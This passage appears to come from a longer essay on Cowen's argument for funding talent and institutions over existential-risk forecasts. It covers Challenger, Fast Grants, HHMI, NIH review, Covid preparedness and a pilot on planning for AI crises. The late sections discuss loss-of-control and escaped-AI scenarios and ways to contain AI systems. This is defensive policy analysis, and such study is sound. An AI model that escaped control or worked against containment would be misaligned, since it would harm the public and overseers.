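Forecasters can use records of past failures, yet Cowen contrasts human frailty with prediction, as if a donor who understood frailty could do without prediction. The range safety officer's estimate came from counting failed rockets. Feynman used a similar method for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that time, after engineers had fixed many early faults. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds equalled 500 missions for one engine, and the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

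Near misses are even more useful, because they are more common than disasters. Feynman points out that if the chance of losing a shuttle really were 1 in 100,000, engineers would see only perfect flights. Eroded seals and cracked blades were evidence of a much higher risk long before anyone died.

This works less well for existential risk, where forecasters would have to extrapolate from leaks and false alarms to the end of humanity. It also depends on honest records. A forecaster in 1980 who relied on Soviet public health reports would have blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on bad meat, and one who relied on the public record of American nuclear weapons would have missed most of what Sagan found. Organisations that hide their failures make accidents more likely and forecasts worse, so donors interested in forecasting have good reason to care about institutions.

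NASA's experience gives Cowen some support. The engineers had a roughly correct estimate, but the managers ignored it. Paying someone to refine it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 70 would have been a waste, because the managers would have ignored that too. The military also failed to act on what engineers knew about nuclear weapons. Between 1968 and 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories worked out how to protect warheads against fires and plane crashes, but the military kept older, less safe weapons on alert until 1990.

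The same history is also awkward for Cowen. NASA's officials explained that uncrewed flight used "numerical probability", whereas crewed flight had a different philosophy and relied on "engineering judgment". Like Cowen, they preferred to trust capable people and established procedures over numerical forecasts. NASA did have some of the best engineers in the world and, as Vaughan found, it followed its decision procedure faithfully.

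Without numbers, everyone at NASA could agree that the risk was acceptable while disagreeing about its size by a factor of a thousand. Feynman exposed the disagreement by asking for probabilities. If someone had made the managers defend 1 in 100,000 before the launch, they would have had to explain why their rocket was thousands of times safer than the 2,900 before it. FTX lacked even basic controls, such as a reliable list of its own bank accounts. NASA had plenty of controls and talent, but no rule that the launch date had to take the engineers' estimate into account.

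## Funding talent

Cowen claims that gifted people are a better investment than finer forecasts. He doesn't claim that they guarantee safety, so the loss of Challenger despite its talented engineers doesn't contradict him. Before FTX collapsed, he had helped set up two programmes that gave people money quickly and with few conditions, though neither aimed mainly at existential risk.

### Emergent Ventures

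Cowen (2018), in *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment*, explains how the first programme works and invites readers to think of it as "a bet on my own personal judgment". Applicants send a proposal of up to 1,500 words to the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Cowen reads every proposal himself, without a screening committee, because he doesn't want anyone to stop the "crazy" ones before he sees them. He consults referees when he needs to, then decides. About a year later, the recipient sends him a one- or two-page report.

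Tyler Cowen's grant program started small. By May 2019 he had raised a little over $4.25 million, including $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019). The first recipients included an economics student who needed a small travel grant and a teenager in India designing brain-computer interfaces for people with disabilities. One applicant, a senior editor at a big American newspaper, asked for career advice instead of money.

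In answers to a questionnaire for research funders, Cowen says that people, mostly previous winners, recommend candidates to him almost every day. He names timidity as the most common mistake in proposals. But in Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, he explains that he has turned down ambitious proposals because they lacked the detail to convince him they would work, and clever ones because their fields already had plenty of money. So he judges projects as well as people. He also says the programme couldn't grow tenfold, because it takes so much of his own time.

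### Fast Grants

Fortune (2023) reports that the second programme, Fast Grants, began with a five-minute phone call in March 2020. Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, worried that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, was too slow to fund work on Covid-19. Fast Grants opened about ten days after they had the idea.

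The founders describe the results in an account published by the venture capital firm a16z (2021). Scientists could complete the form in under half an hour, and the first winners heard within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks. Only people who ran their own research groups and were already working on Covid-19 could apply. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications in perhaps 20 to 40 hours each. That is roughly four to eight minutes of reviewing time per application, although every winner had at least three reviews. A project could win if only one or two reviewers were enthusiastic.

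The programme made more than 260 grants from a fund of over $50 million. Recipients could change their plans freely as long as they stayed within Covid-19 research. They had to send the founders one paragraph a month and publish their results openly.

When the founders of Fast Grants surveyed recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. But scientists have little reason to tell a funder that its money made no difference, and the founders concede that most recipients might eventually have found money elsewhere. Their best guess is that Fast Grants brought some important work forward by about six months, but they don't think it affected the arrival of vaccines. Fast Grants also funded American drug trials, but very few took place, usually because university review boards were slow to approve them.

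Fast Grants is better evidence for the value of speed and light paperwork than for anyone's ability to discover talent. Its founders had expected to find good scientists at less famous universities whom other funders had overlooked. Instead, a large share of the money went to places like Stanford and MIT, where many recipients had little or no other funding for this work.

### Why back people before the danger is known

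Fast Grants spent less than 3% of its money on overheads, partly because it used systems that Cowen's team had built for Emergent Ventures, before Covid-19 and for different purposes. A general capacity to find and pay people thus proved useful in an emergency, which is what Cowen hopes for.

People can also switch to a new danger, so their funder doesn't have to foresee it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* includes a report from a small team that worked on statistics for complex clinical trials, with support from the Future Fund. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, the team concluded that powerful AI might arrive sooner than they had thought, and moved to AI safety. Two of them later worked at Anthropic on research into how language models work internally.

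An example with invented numbers shows when this flexibility is worth having. Suppose only one of ten hazards will matter. A specialist in that hazard has a value of 1, a specialist in any other has a value of 0, and a generalist has a value of 0.3 whichever hazard it is. If the ten are equally likely, a specialist chosen at random has an expected value of 0.1, so the generalist is the better choice. The specialist is the better choice if the donor has more than a 30% chance of picking the right hazard.

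Ord and the superforecasters both put AI's share of the total risk above 30%, so a donor who trusted either estimate would hire the AI specialist over a generalist who is 30% as useful. If the generalist were 40% as useful, a donor who trusted the superforecasters' figure of 38% would hire the generalist instead. Cowen's argument therefore holds only if the dangers are quite hard to rank or talented people are very adaptable.

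### The Howard Hughes comparison

In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the riskiest of his three proposed projects. He put nearly all his effort into that project anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the technique it produced. The story proves little on its own, because we rarely hear from scientists whose gambles failed.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses the story to introduce a much more systematic comparison of NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder. HHMI says it supports "people, not projects". It usually appoints scientists for five years, typically renews them at least once and lets them change direction. Scientists it drops keep their funding for a two-year wind-down. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and NIH is much less forgiving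 of failure at renewal.

The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chooses people who are already outstanding, so comparing them with average scientists would credit the funding with the effects of their existing talent. The economists instead compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still had to win grants from funders such as NIH.

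Even these two groups differed, so the economists used each scientist's record to estimate *p*, the chance that HHMI would have appointed them. They weighted the scientists in the comparison group in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), so someone with a 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance. After they removed people who had no good match in the other group, 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others remained. They then compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments.

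| Papers published | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before | 35% more |

In the last row, which comes from a simpler comparison between the groups, HHMI's scientists had more hits and more flops. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, they should have had fewer flops, so the result suggests that secure funding encouraged them to take risks.

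The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments. Cowen asks for a report after about one year, and says that anyone who can't show value or progress in a short report probably hasn't produced any. An HHMI scientist midway through a risky change of direction might have struggled to meet that standard.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so its judges may have picked people who would have done bolder work anyway. HHMI also gives its investigators generous budgets. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants, which matters a lot to a donor with a fixed sum to spend. Nintil, a blog that covers science funding, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

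HHMI's results may be a particularly poor guide to funding young people. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A teenager with a grant from Emergent Ventures has no tenured job, though he may have less of a career to lose.

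None of these studies measures safety. A paper on how to make influenza spread more easily could be among the 1% most cited in its year, and it would then count as a success under the economists' method.

### How well reviewers predict success

Funding people works best if someone can tell in advance who will do well. Most of the evidence comes from a related task, scoring research proposals, in which reviewers consider the applicant's record as well as the plan. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy finds several studies in which reviewers' scores predict later impact. One, by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, covers more than 100,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

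NIH ranks grant applications by percentile, and lower is better. Li and Agha compared applicants with similar backgrounds and publication records and found that a percentile about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The reviewers had apparently noticed something that the applicants' CVs did not show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. If one grant were picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have had the better score about 54%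 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

The two findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, a score ten points better was associated with about 96 more citations per grant. That difference matters over thousands of grants, but the standard deviation across Li and Agha's sample was 574 citations, so the scores are almost useless for choosing between two strong proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and let a lottery decide among them.

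Cowen may have an easier job than NIH's reviewers, because almost anyone can apply to him and weak proposals should be easy to spot. But he says he wants unusual people with big ideas, and the NIH evidence gives little reason to think anyone can reliably tell the exceptional from the very good.

### Choosing people is also forecasting

When Cowen gives someone a grant, he is predicting that the person will do something valuable with it. So his contrast between investing in talent and fine-tuning predictions is partly misleading, as his own phrase about a bet on his judgement suggests.

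This kind of prediction has a big advantage over forecasts of extinction because the results arrive within years. Cowen could write down the probability that each applicant will meet some definition of success within five years, then score his predictions. He would have to follow rejected applicants too. Suppose 10% of the people he funds succeed, compared with 5% of those he narrowly rejects. He would need to track about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Tracking that many people would take a lot of work, but it is possible.

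A good score would show that he can pick successful people, but not that their success makes extinction less likely, which is the part of premise 4 with the least evidence. Programmes that train people to work on a particular danger come a little closer to showing that effect. MATS, for example, pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and can count how many of its alumni go on to work in the field. The count needs a comparison group, and it is more convincing if someone outside the programme does the counting. If, hypothetically, 80% of alumni found such jobs but so did 60% of the applicants who just missed a place, a donor could credit the programme with only about 20 percentage points. The donor would still have to judge whether the alumni's research made AI any safer.

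### Bankman-Fried as a talent pick

Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried on 6 January 2022, ten months before FTX failed. In the interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Cowen asks what "extra factor" made Bankman-Fried better at trading than all the other smart, hardworking people. He later says that many effective altruists would make "an okay number 17 in an organization", but that people like Bankman-Fried, who make things happen, are scarce.

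In *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried*, Cowen (2022) recommended the podcast episode to his readers. "Excellent" may have been just courtesy to a guest, and many others admired Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on doing good through one's career, had presented him as a positive example of ambition, but withdrew the endorsement on 17 November 2022.

One of Bankman-Fried's answers in the interview was a warning sign. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised some technical caveats but did not refuse. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, which is more than the one at the start, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. When Cowen suggested that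 this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

It would be unfair to say that Cowen should have detected a fraud, since many philosophers defend alarming answers to thought experiments without committing fraud. But if failing to foresee FTX's collapse counts against the Future Fund's forecasts, admiring Bankman-Fried must count against Cowen's judgment of talent. The second inference is stronger, because assessing a founder in conversation is very similar to assessing a grant applicant, whereas judging a donor's solvency has little to do with forecasting pandemics. Still, admiring Bankman-Fried was one mistake, and it is weak evidence about the many people Cowen has funded.

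### Bad picks and harmful ones

Cowen could reply that he was right about the talent. Bankman-Fried built an enormous business very quickly, but he lacked honesty and prudence. A funder can look for those qualities too. Cowen says in the questionnaire that he is keen to choose winners whose conduct fits the programme's ethics, but that he has no systematic data on how applicants behave. Referrals from previous winners may help, because some of them will have worked with the applicant. Winners may also vouch too easily for their friends. Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had volunteered information about his conduct years earlier, and leaders of effective altruism gave it too little weight.

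A funder can also succeed despite some bad picks if the good ones are good enough. According to the Good Science Project, a study of a US National Science Foundation programme of small, quickly awarded grants found that about one in ten led to transformative results. At that rate, the programme can succeed even if the other grants achieve nothing.

That works because the worst result in such a programme is usually a wasted grant. A grant meant to reduce existential risk can instead increase it. Suppose a donor funds 100 people, and ten of them each lower the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. If one of the others raises it by 0.02 points, the portfolio has made extinction more likely. Keeping the grants small doesn't solve this, because a talented person can raise much more money elsewhere, as Bankman-Fried did when he caused most of his damage with billions of dollars of other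 people's money.

Talented people can be dangerous even when they are honest. In April 2022 Cowen announced a special round of Emergent Ventures to find gifted AI researchers in emerging economies, according to the EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*. Cowen expects AI to do much more good than harm, so it made sense for him to fund this. A donor who believes Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of existential risk from AI would first want to know whether the researchers planned to make AI more powerful or easier to control.

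A donor could answer only part of that question from the applicants' plans. Azoulay and colleagues found that after their appointment, HHMI scientists worked on topics that overlapped about 10% less with their earlier ones than the comparison group's did. Freedom is meant to have this effect, but it leaves a donor unsure what work she is funding. For example, the statisticians who moved from clinical trials to AI safety might have decided to build more powerful models instead.

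Someone who funds talent to reduce existential risk therefore needs at least a rough forecast of which work is dangerous. She can refuse to fund research that makes viruses more contagious without deciding whether the risk from engineered pandemics is Ord's 1 in 30 or the superforecasters' 1 in 10,000. This judgment is harder for AI, because research that makes a system easier to control can also make it more useful and speed up its development. A funder of talent may well not need precise forecasts, but Premise 4 is too strong if it means she needs none.

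### Forecasting contests as a talent search

In the 2026 argument over forecasting grants, one commenter defended forecasting contests as a way to find talented people. Joel Becker, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, later joined METR. Eli Lifland, another strong forecaster, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. The commenter argued that if money is plentiful and good people are scarce, finding them might be worth the cost of the contests.

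The critic who had started the argument suspected that such people would have done well anyway. A lawyer replied that he could never have worked with the research group Epoch AI without his forecasting record on Metaculus. The critic objected that this was a forecasting job. The lawyer replied that most of the report he had co-written there, on how fast companies could produce robots, was ordinary research and data collection.

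The critic eventually agreed that contests were an acceptable way to find talent, but said that few people had used them for that. He also asked whether contests favoured people who were trying to do good. There is no obvious reason why they should, and Bankman-Fried might have done very well in one. Still, unlike an interview, a contest gives a funder a score that anyone can check.

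## Funding institutions

A talented person can switch to working on a new danger within weeks. Institutions change much more slowly, but they can outlast the people who run them, and some can make rules that bind everyone. A donor who follows Cowen's advice has to choose which institutions to fund, and that is hard without some idea of what they should protect people from.

### Broad and targeted grants

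Nick Beckstead considered this choice in his doctoral thesis, long before he ran the Future Fund. He placed ways of improving the far future on a spectrum from targeted to broad (Beckstead, 2013). Targeted work has a specific aim, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting Earth. Broad work, such as better education for talented young people, would have benefits that spread in ways nobody can foresee. He admitted that no one knew where on the spectrum the best opportunities lay. In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the broad option as improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges (Beckstead, 2013).

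In his argument for broad work, quoted in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, he imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants people to have them one day. Designing telephones would waste this person's time, because they know nothing about electricity. They would do better to become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies. The writer Gwern Branwen makes the same point with an Englishman of 1500 who wants to prevent the end of the world and therefore spends his life studying the Devil.

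Toby Ord replies that these comparisons are misleading, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. We can study nuclear weapons in a way that no one in 1500 could have. He adds that broad work already gets tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work.

A simple model shows why the ratio of the budgets matters. Suppose spending *x* on a cause produces a benefit of *B* × ln(*x*), so that each doubling of the budget does the same amount of good. The next dollar then produces *B*/*x*. If broad work has 10,000 times the budget of targeted work, its *B* must also be 10,000 times as large for its next dollar to do as much good.

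But the broad total includes a great deal of money that has little to do with existential risk. Most school budgets count as broad spending, and almost none of that money goes to teaching officials how to handle an engineered virus. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, say that institutional reform can itself be more targeted or more broad. A grant for a laboratory safety inspectorate, for example, funds an institution but is targeted, because the funder has already decided that laboratory leaks are worth worrying about.

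By 2017, Beckstead had become less sceptical of targeted work. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, that the case for reducing the risk of catastrophe was more straightforward, and that plans for better decision-making were "a lot fuzzier". His examples of such plans included building on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research and getting more of society to use it. Beckstead had therefore already classed better prediction as a way of improving institutions when Cowen criticised his fund for its predictions.

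### Reforms for the long term

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill make the idea of investing in institutions more concrete. They note that governments spend over $25 trillion a year, while elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. They blame this short horizon on poor information about the future, a lack of concern for people not yet born, and elections that reward quick, visible benefits. They propose four reforms.

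The first is a set of research bodies inside government that report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Good information would make officials more willing to invest in the future, and publishing it would let voters punish those who ignored it. America had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports "useful" to "very useful". Congress stopped funding it five years later, so approval from the people who use its reports may not be enough to keep such a body funded. Governments also receive more expert advice than they can absorb, and another report may go unread. John and MacAskill suggest that the law could require legislators to read and answer the reports.

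The second is a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would give the government non-binding advice on behalf of future generations. They would not need to win elections or raise campaign money, so they could look further ahead. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. But politicians had reason to listen in that case, because abortion affected living voters who cared intensely about it. No government has yet tried a permanent assembly for people who can't vote.

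The third is the posterity impact statement, a version of the environmental assessments that many governments require before a big project. Legislators would have to publish the long-term effects of a bill and say how they would reduce any harm. In the strictest version, they would also pay an insurance premium, which someone would have to calculate, to cover the expected damage. A bill in the British House of Lords called for assessments reaching at least 25 years ahead, as far as the longest of Tetlock's tests, which had mixed results.

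The most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament that represents only future generations and can block legislation. Its members' pensions would depend on how things turned out decades later. In one version, a later house would set the pensions of an earlier one, knowing that its own successors would judge its decision. This is meant to make every house think far ahead, but if successive houses share a mistake, each will reward the previous one for making it. Reciprocal scoring in the forecasting tournament has the same weakness.

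John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and doubt that powerful institutions of this kind can currently survive a change of government. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary from 2008 to 2012. These two commissioners and the Office of Technology Assessment lasted about 11 years on average. The sample is tiny and leaves out survivors such as Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures. Still, a donor should not assume that an institution she helps create this decade will still exist when a danger arises in 2080.

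Three of the four reforms also rely heavily on forecasts. The research bodies would produce them, the impact statements would consist of them, and the upper house would work towards long-term targets that experts update when their predictions prove wrong. Funding these reforms would therefore support more long-range prediction, even if the funder chose institutions because she distrusts it.

An institution can also do harm by acting on a wrong forecast. A critic in *evaluation of longtermist institutional reform* points to confident twentieth-century predictions that a growing population would run out of resources. These inspired mass sterilisation and population control in India and China, but the people who were vaguely optimistic about growing more food turned out to be right. The critic doesn't suggest that John and MacAskill would endorse such policies. But a body with a mandate to protect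 the future and the power to overrule people alive today could make the same mistake, and the more power it had, the more harm a wrong forecast could do.

### Preparedness, trust and Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusual test of whether highly rated institutions perform well in a disaster. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on how ready they were for an outbreak. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then had very high death tolls.

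The first analyses were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index, and a similar assessment by the World Health Organization, with deaths up to July 2020. The two sets of scores correlated strongly with each other (*r* = 0.82) but only weakly with deaths per million people (0.31 and 0.37). Both weak correlations were positive, so higher-scoring countries tended to report more deaths.

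*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger study, covering 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers estimated each country's infection rate and the share of infected people who died, then adjusted both figures for conditions that governments can do little about in the short run, such as altitude, climate and the age of the population. They tested whether the adjusted figures were related to 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten of social and political conditions.

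None of the preparedness measures was meaningfully associated with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Countries with less corruption and more trust in government and in other people had fewer infections. In middle- and high-income countries, trust and low corruption were also associated with higher vaccination rates. The researchers calculated that, if these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13%.

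With 29 measures, one or two should pass the usual 5% significance test by luck even if none matters. Luck is unlikely to explain why several related measures of trust and corruption gave consistent results, but it is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. Most of the variation in infection rates between countries also remained unexplained.

Later studies were more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic (*r* = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (*r* = −0.55). A country might have had the bad luck to get the virus early but still have been well prepared for the vaccination campaign.

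Poor record-keeping can also make a badly prepared country look successful. Suppose a prepared country has 2,000 deaths per million people and counts 95% of them, while an unprepared one has 3,000 and counts 40%. The official figures are 1,900 and 1,200, so the unprepared country looks better. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) corrected for missing data, and the apparent link between higher preparedness scores and more deaths disappeared. After a further adjustment for age, higher scores went with death rates about 10% lower, though the margin of error extended to zero difference. A 2023 analysis by Ledesma and others, which used age-adjusted excess deaths, also found that better-prepared countries did better. One of the 2024 paper's authors works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative,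 which helped to create the index, but that is no reason to dismiss the correction, because any critic of the index would have to make it too.

Age probably matters less in comparisons among similar countries. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, adjusted excess deaths for age in a selection of countries and found that the ranking hardly changed. The richer countries in that selection tended to have fewer excess deaths. This makes it harder to credit a preparedness plan, because wealth also pays for hospitals and competent officials.

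The evidence from other disasters is similar. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that richer countries have about as many natural disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths from them, and that democracies and countries with better institutions also have fewer deaths. Together, these studies make it quite plausible that good institutions save lives, but they provide much less evidence about whether a donor can create such institutions.

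Trusting societies differ from others in many ways that could have reduced infections, including habits and living arrangements that no survey measured. Even if trust itself did the work, a grant's effect has two parts:

Infections prevented per dollar = (infections prevented per unit of trust) × (units of trust gained per dollar)

Bollyky and colleagues estimate only the first part. Denmark's trust developed over generations, and nobody knows how much of it a foundation could reproduce by spending, say, $10 million on public information. It might be almost none, and a campaign that seemed manipulative could even reduce trust. The value of trust also depends on the quality of the advice, since a trusting public would follow bad guidance just as faithfully.

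### Britain prepares for influenza

Britain's government correctly predicted a pandemic, but it expected influenza rather than a coronavirus. An influenza pandemic was at the top of its national risk register between 2008 and 2020, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Citing Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, among other sources, they write that the country's preparations had failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

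This matters because asking sick people to stay at home works only if sick people do most of the spreading. Let *R*₀ be the number of people each case infects when nobody takes precautions, *s* the share of that spread that comes from people with symptoms, and *e* the share of their spread that isolation prevents. Then:

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *e* × *s*)

The same isolation plan, carried out equally well, can stop one disease and fail against another, depending on how much of the spread comes from people with symptoms. Suppose *R*₀ is 2.5 and isolation prevents 80% of the spread from people with symptoms. If they cause all the spread, *R* falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. If they cause half of it, *R* falls only to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing.

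A more accurate probability of pandemic influenza would not have helped. A yearly chance of either 2% or 4% was enough to rank it as the top risk, and neither figure would have shown that the plan depended on visible symptoms. This supports Cowen's complaint about fine-tuning. But the government did need a different forecast, of how likely the next pandemic virus was to spread without visible symptoms. Even a rough estimate, such as "perhaps one in five", would have been enough to justify a second plan.

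The case counts more against Cowen's faith in institutions. Britain had a permanent process for identifying dangers, which gave ministers correct warnings of a pandemic for 12 years, but officials prepared too narrowly. Hubris need not explain their failure, since most people would consider it responsible to plan for the danger at the top of an official list. An official review of the method later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another.

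The government's risk assessment also has cut-offs that suit floods better than extinction. Mengesha and colleagues report that it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 105,000 a year, which is just below the likelihood cut-off. Their estimate for extinction from AI, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is high enough, but an official who expected the danger to arrive after 2028 could still leave it out. Whether a risk is likely enough also depends on how officials define the event. Human extinction from engineered diseases, at about 1 in 780,000 a year, falls well below the cut-off, but the death of a tenth of humanity from them is well above it.

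### Planning for many scenarios

Planners in defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood control have developed methods for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the model or the probabilities. They test which preparations would help across many possible futures, rather than preparing only for the most likely one, and revise the plan when agreed warning signs appear.

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applies this approach to AI crises. It covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each danger, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for scenarios covering all eight possible combinations. For cyberattacks, the features were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the system, and whether the system acted without human approval. The final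 library had 28 scenarios.

This procedure is meant to prevent planners from filling the list with whatever frightens them most. An American list of 15 national disaster scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the government's view of what it needed. A varied list may deliberately include unlikely scenarios.

The team then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each of which joins an action to a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". Raters ask whether a capability meets a need in a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could take its place. They also score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government can sort the results with different decision rules:

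| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | meets a need and helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human existence |

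Mobilising government institutions and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in only one of 28 scenarios (4%), while containing AI systems already in use counted in nine (32%). Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, but the ability to shut a system down matters enormously in a few. The worst-case rule was based on only seven scenarios. In a separate comparison, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, systems in use or infrastructure.

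These results illustrate a method and are not yet a guide to spending. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and rated each one at most twice. They say they consider the rankings tentative. In a full exercise, one rater would have to make five judgements about each of 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, or 9,100 in total.

If the rankings held up, a government could start work on coordination before its ministers agreed on how likely an AI disaster is. Mengesha and colleagues suggest inexpensive first steps, such as choosing in advance which agency will lead in each kind of crisis and checking which AI companies and foreign regulators it could call. These steps seem reasonable under any plausible forecast.

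The method still depends partly on probabilities, however, because counting the share of scenarios in which a capability helps treats every scenario as equally important. Suppose one capability helps in 14 scenarios and another in nine. The first scores higher, but the second would be more useful if its nine scenarios accounted for most of the danger. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios determines the weighting.

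The ratings are also forecasts. Anyone who says that shutting down data centres would contain an escaped AI system is predicting what would happen if someone tried it. Conditional forecasts like this avoid the hopeless question of how likely an escape is, but nobody has tested them either, because no government has ever had to shut down data centres for this reason.

A similar exercise might have helped Britain. If planners in 2008 had made "spreads before symptoms" one of their yes-or-no features, half of their pandemic scenarios would have exposed the weakness of the influenza plan. A varied list keeps planners from betting on one scenario, but it covers only the features they think of, and someone would have had to think of this one.

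In the pilot, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and these chances were independent, it would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time. At 50% each, the chance of having all 12 ready would be about 1 in 4,000, and a donor who made one of them certain would raise it only to about 1 in 2,000. The raters may have been too strict about what is indispensable, but if they were roughly right, a donor who pays for a single capability and leaves the rest to chance will achieve very little.

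### Promises and audits

Several AI companies have also published "if-then" commitments, under which a defined level of dangerous capability triggers defined safety measures. These commitments suit deep uncertainty because a company can decide what it will do at a threshold without predicting when it will get there. They still require a threat model to identify which capabilities are dangerous, but not a date or a probability.

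They also need the company to keep its word. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise from the policy it published in February 2026. Mengesha and colleagues write that under the new version, Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals took verifiable measures.

The earlier example of two companies deciding whether to skip a safety test shows why a company might make this change. Each did better by skipping the test, whatever the other did. A company that promises to test regardless therefore does worse by keeping its promise, while a promise to test if the rival also tests could leave both better off, provided each can check on the other. Anthropic's change is therefore defensible, but it also shows how little the original promise could guarantee, since the company that wrote the rule could also remove it.

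A law can change the payoffs. In that example, skipping the test always gains a company 40, so an expected penalty above 40 is enough to make testing the better choice. If *d* is the chance that someone detects a skipped test and *F* is the fine, the condition is:

*d* × *F* > 40

If a company gains 40 from a violation, the fine needed to deter it has to exceed 80 when inspectors catch half of all violations, and 400 when they catch one in ten. A voluntary accord has no fine, so it has to rely on embarrassment, which only works if outsiders can see the breach. According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies publish substantially different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one.

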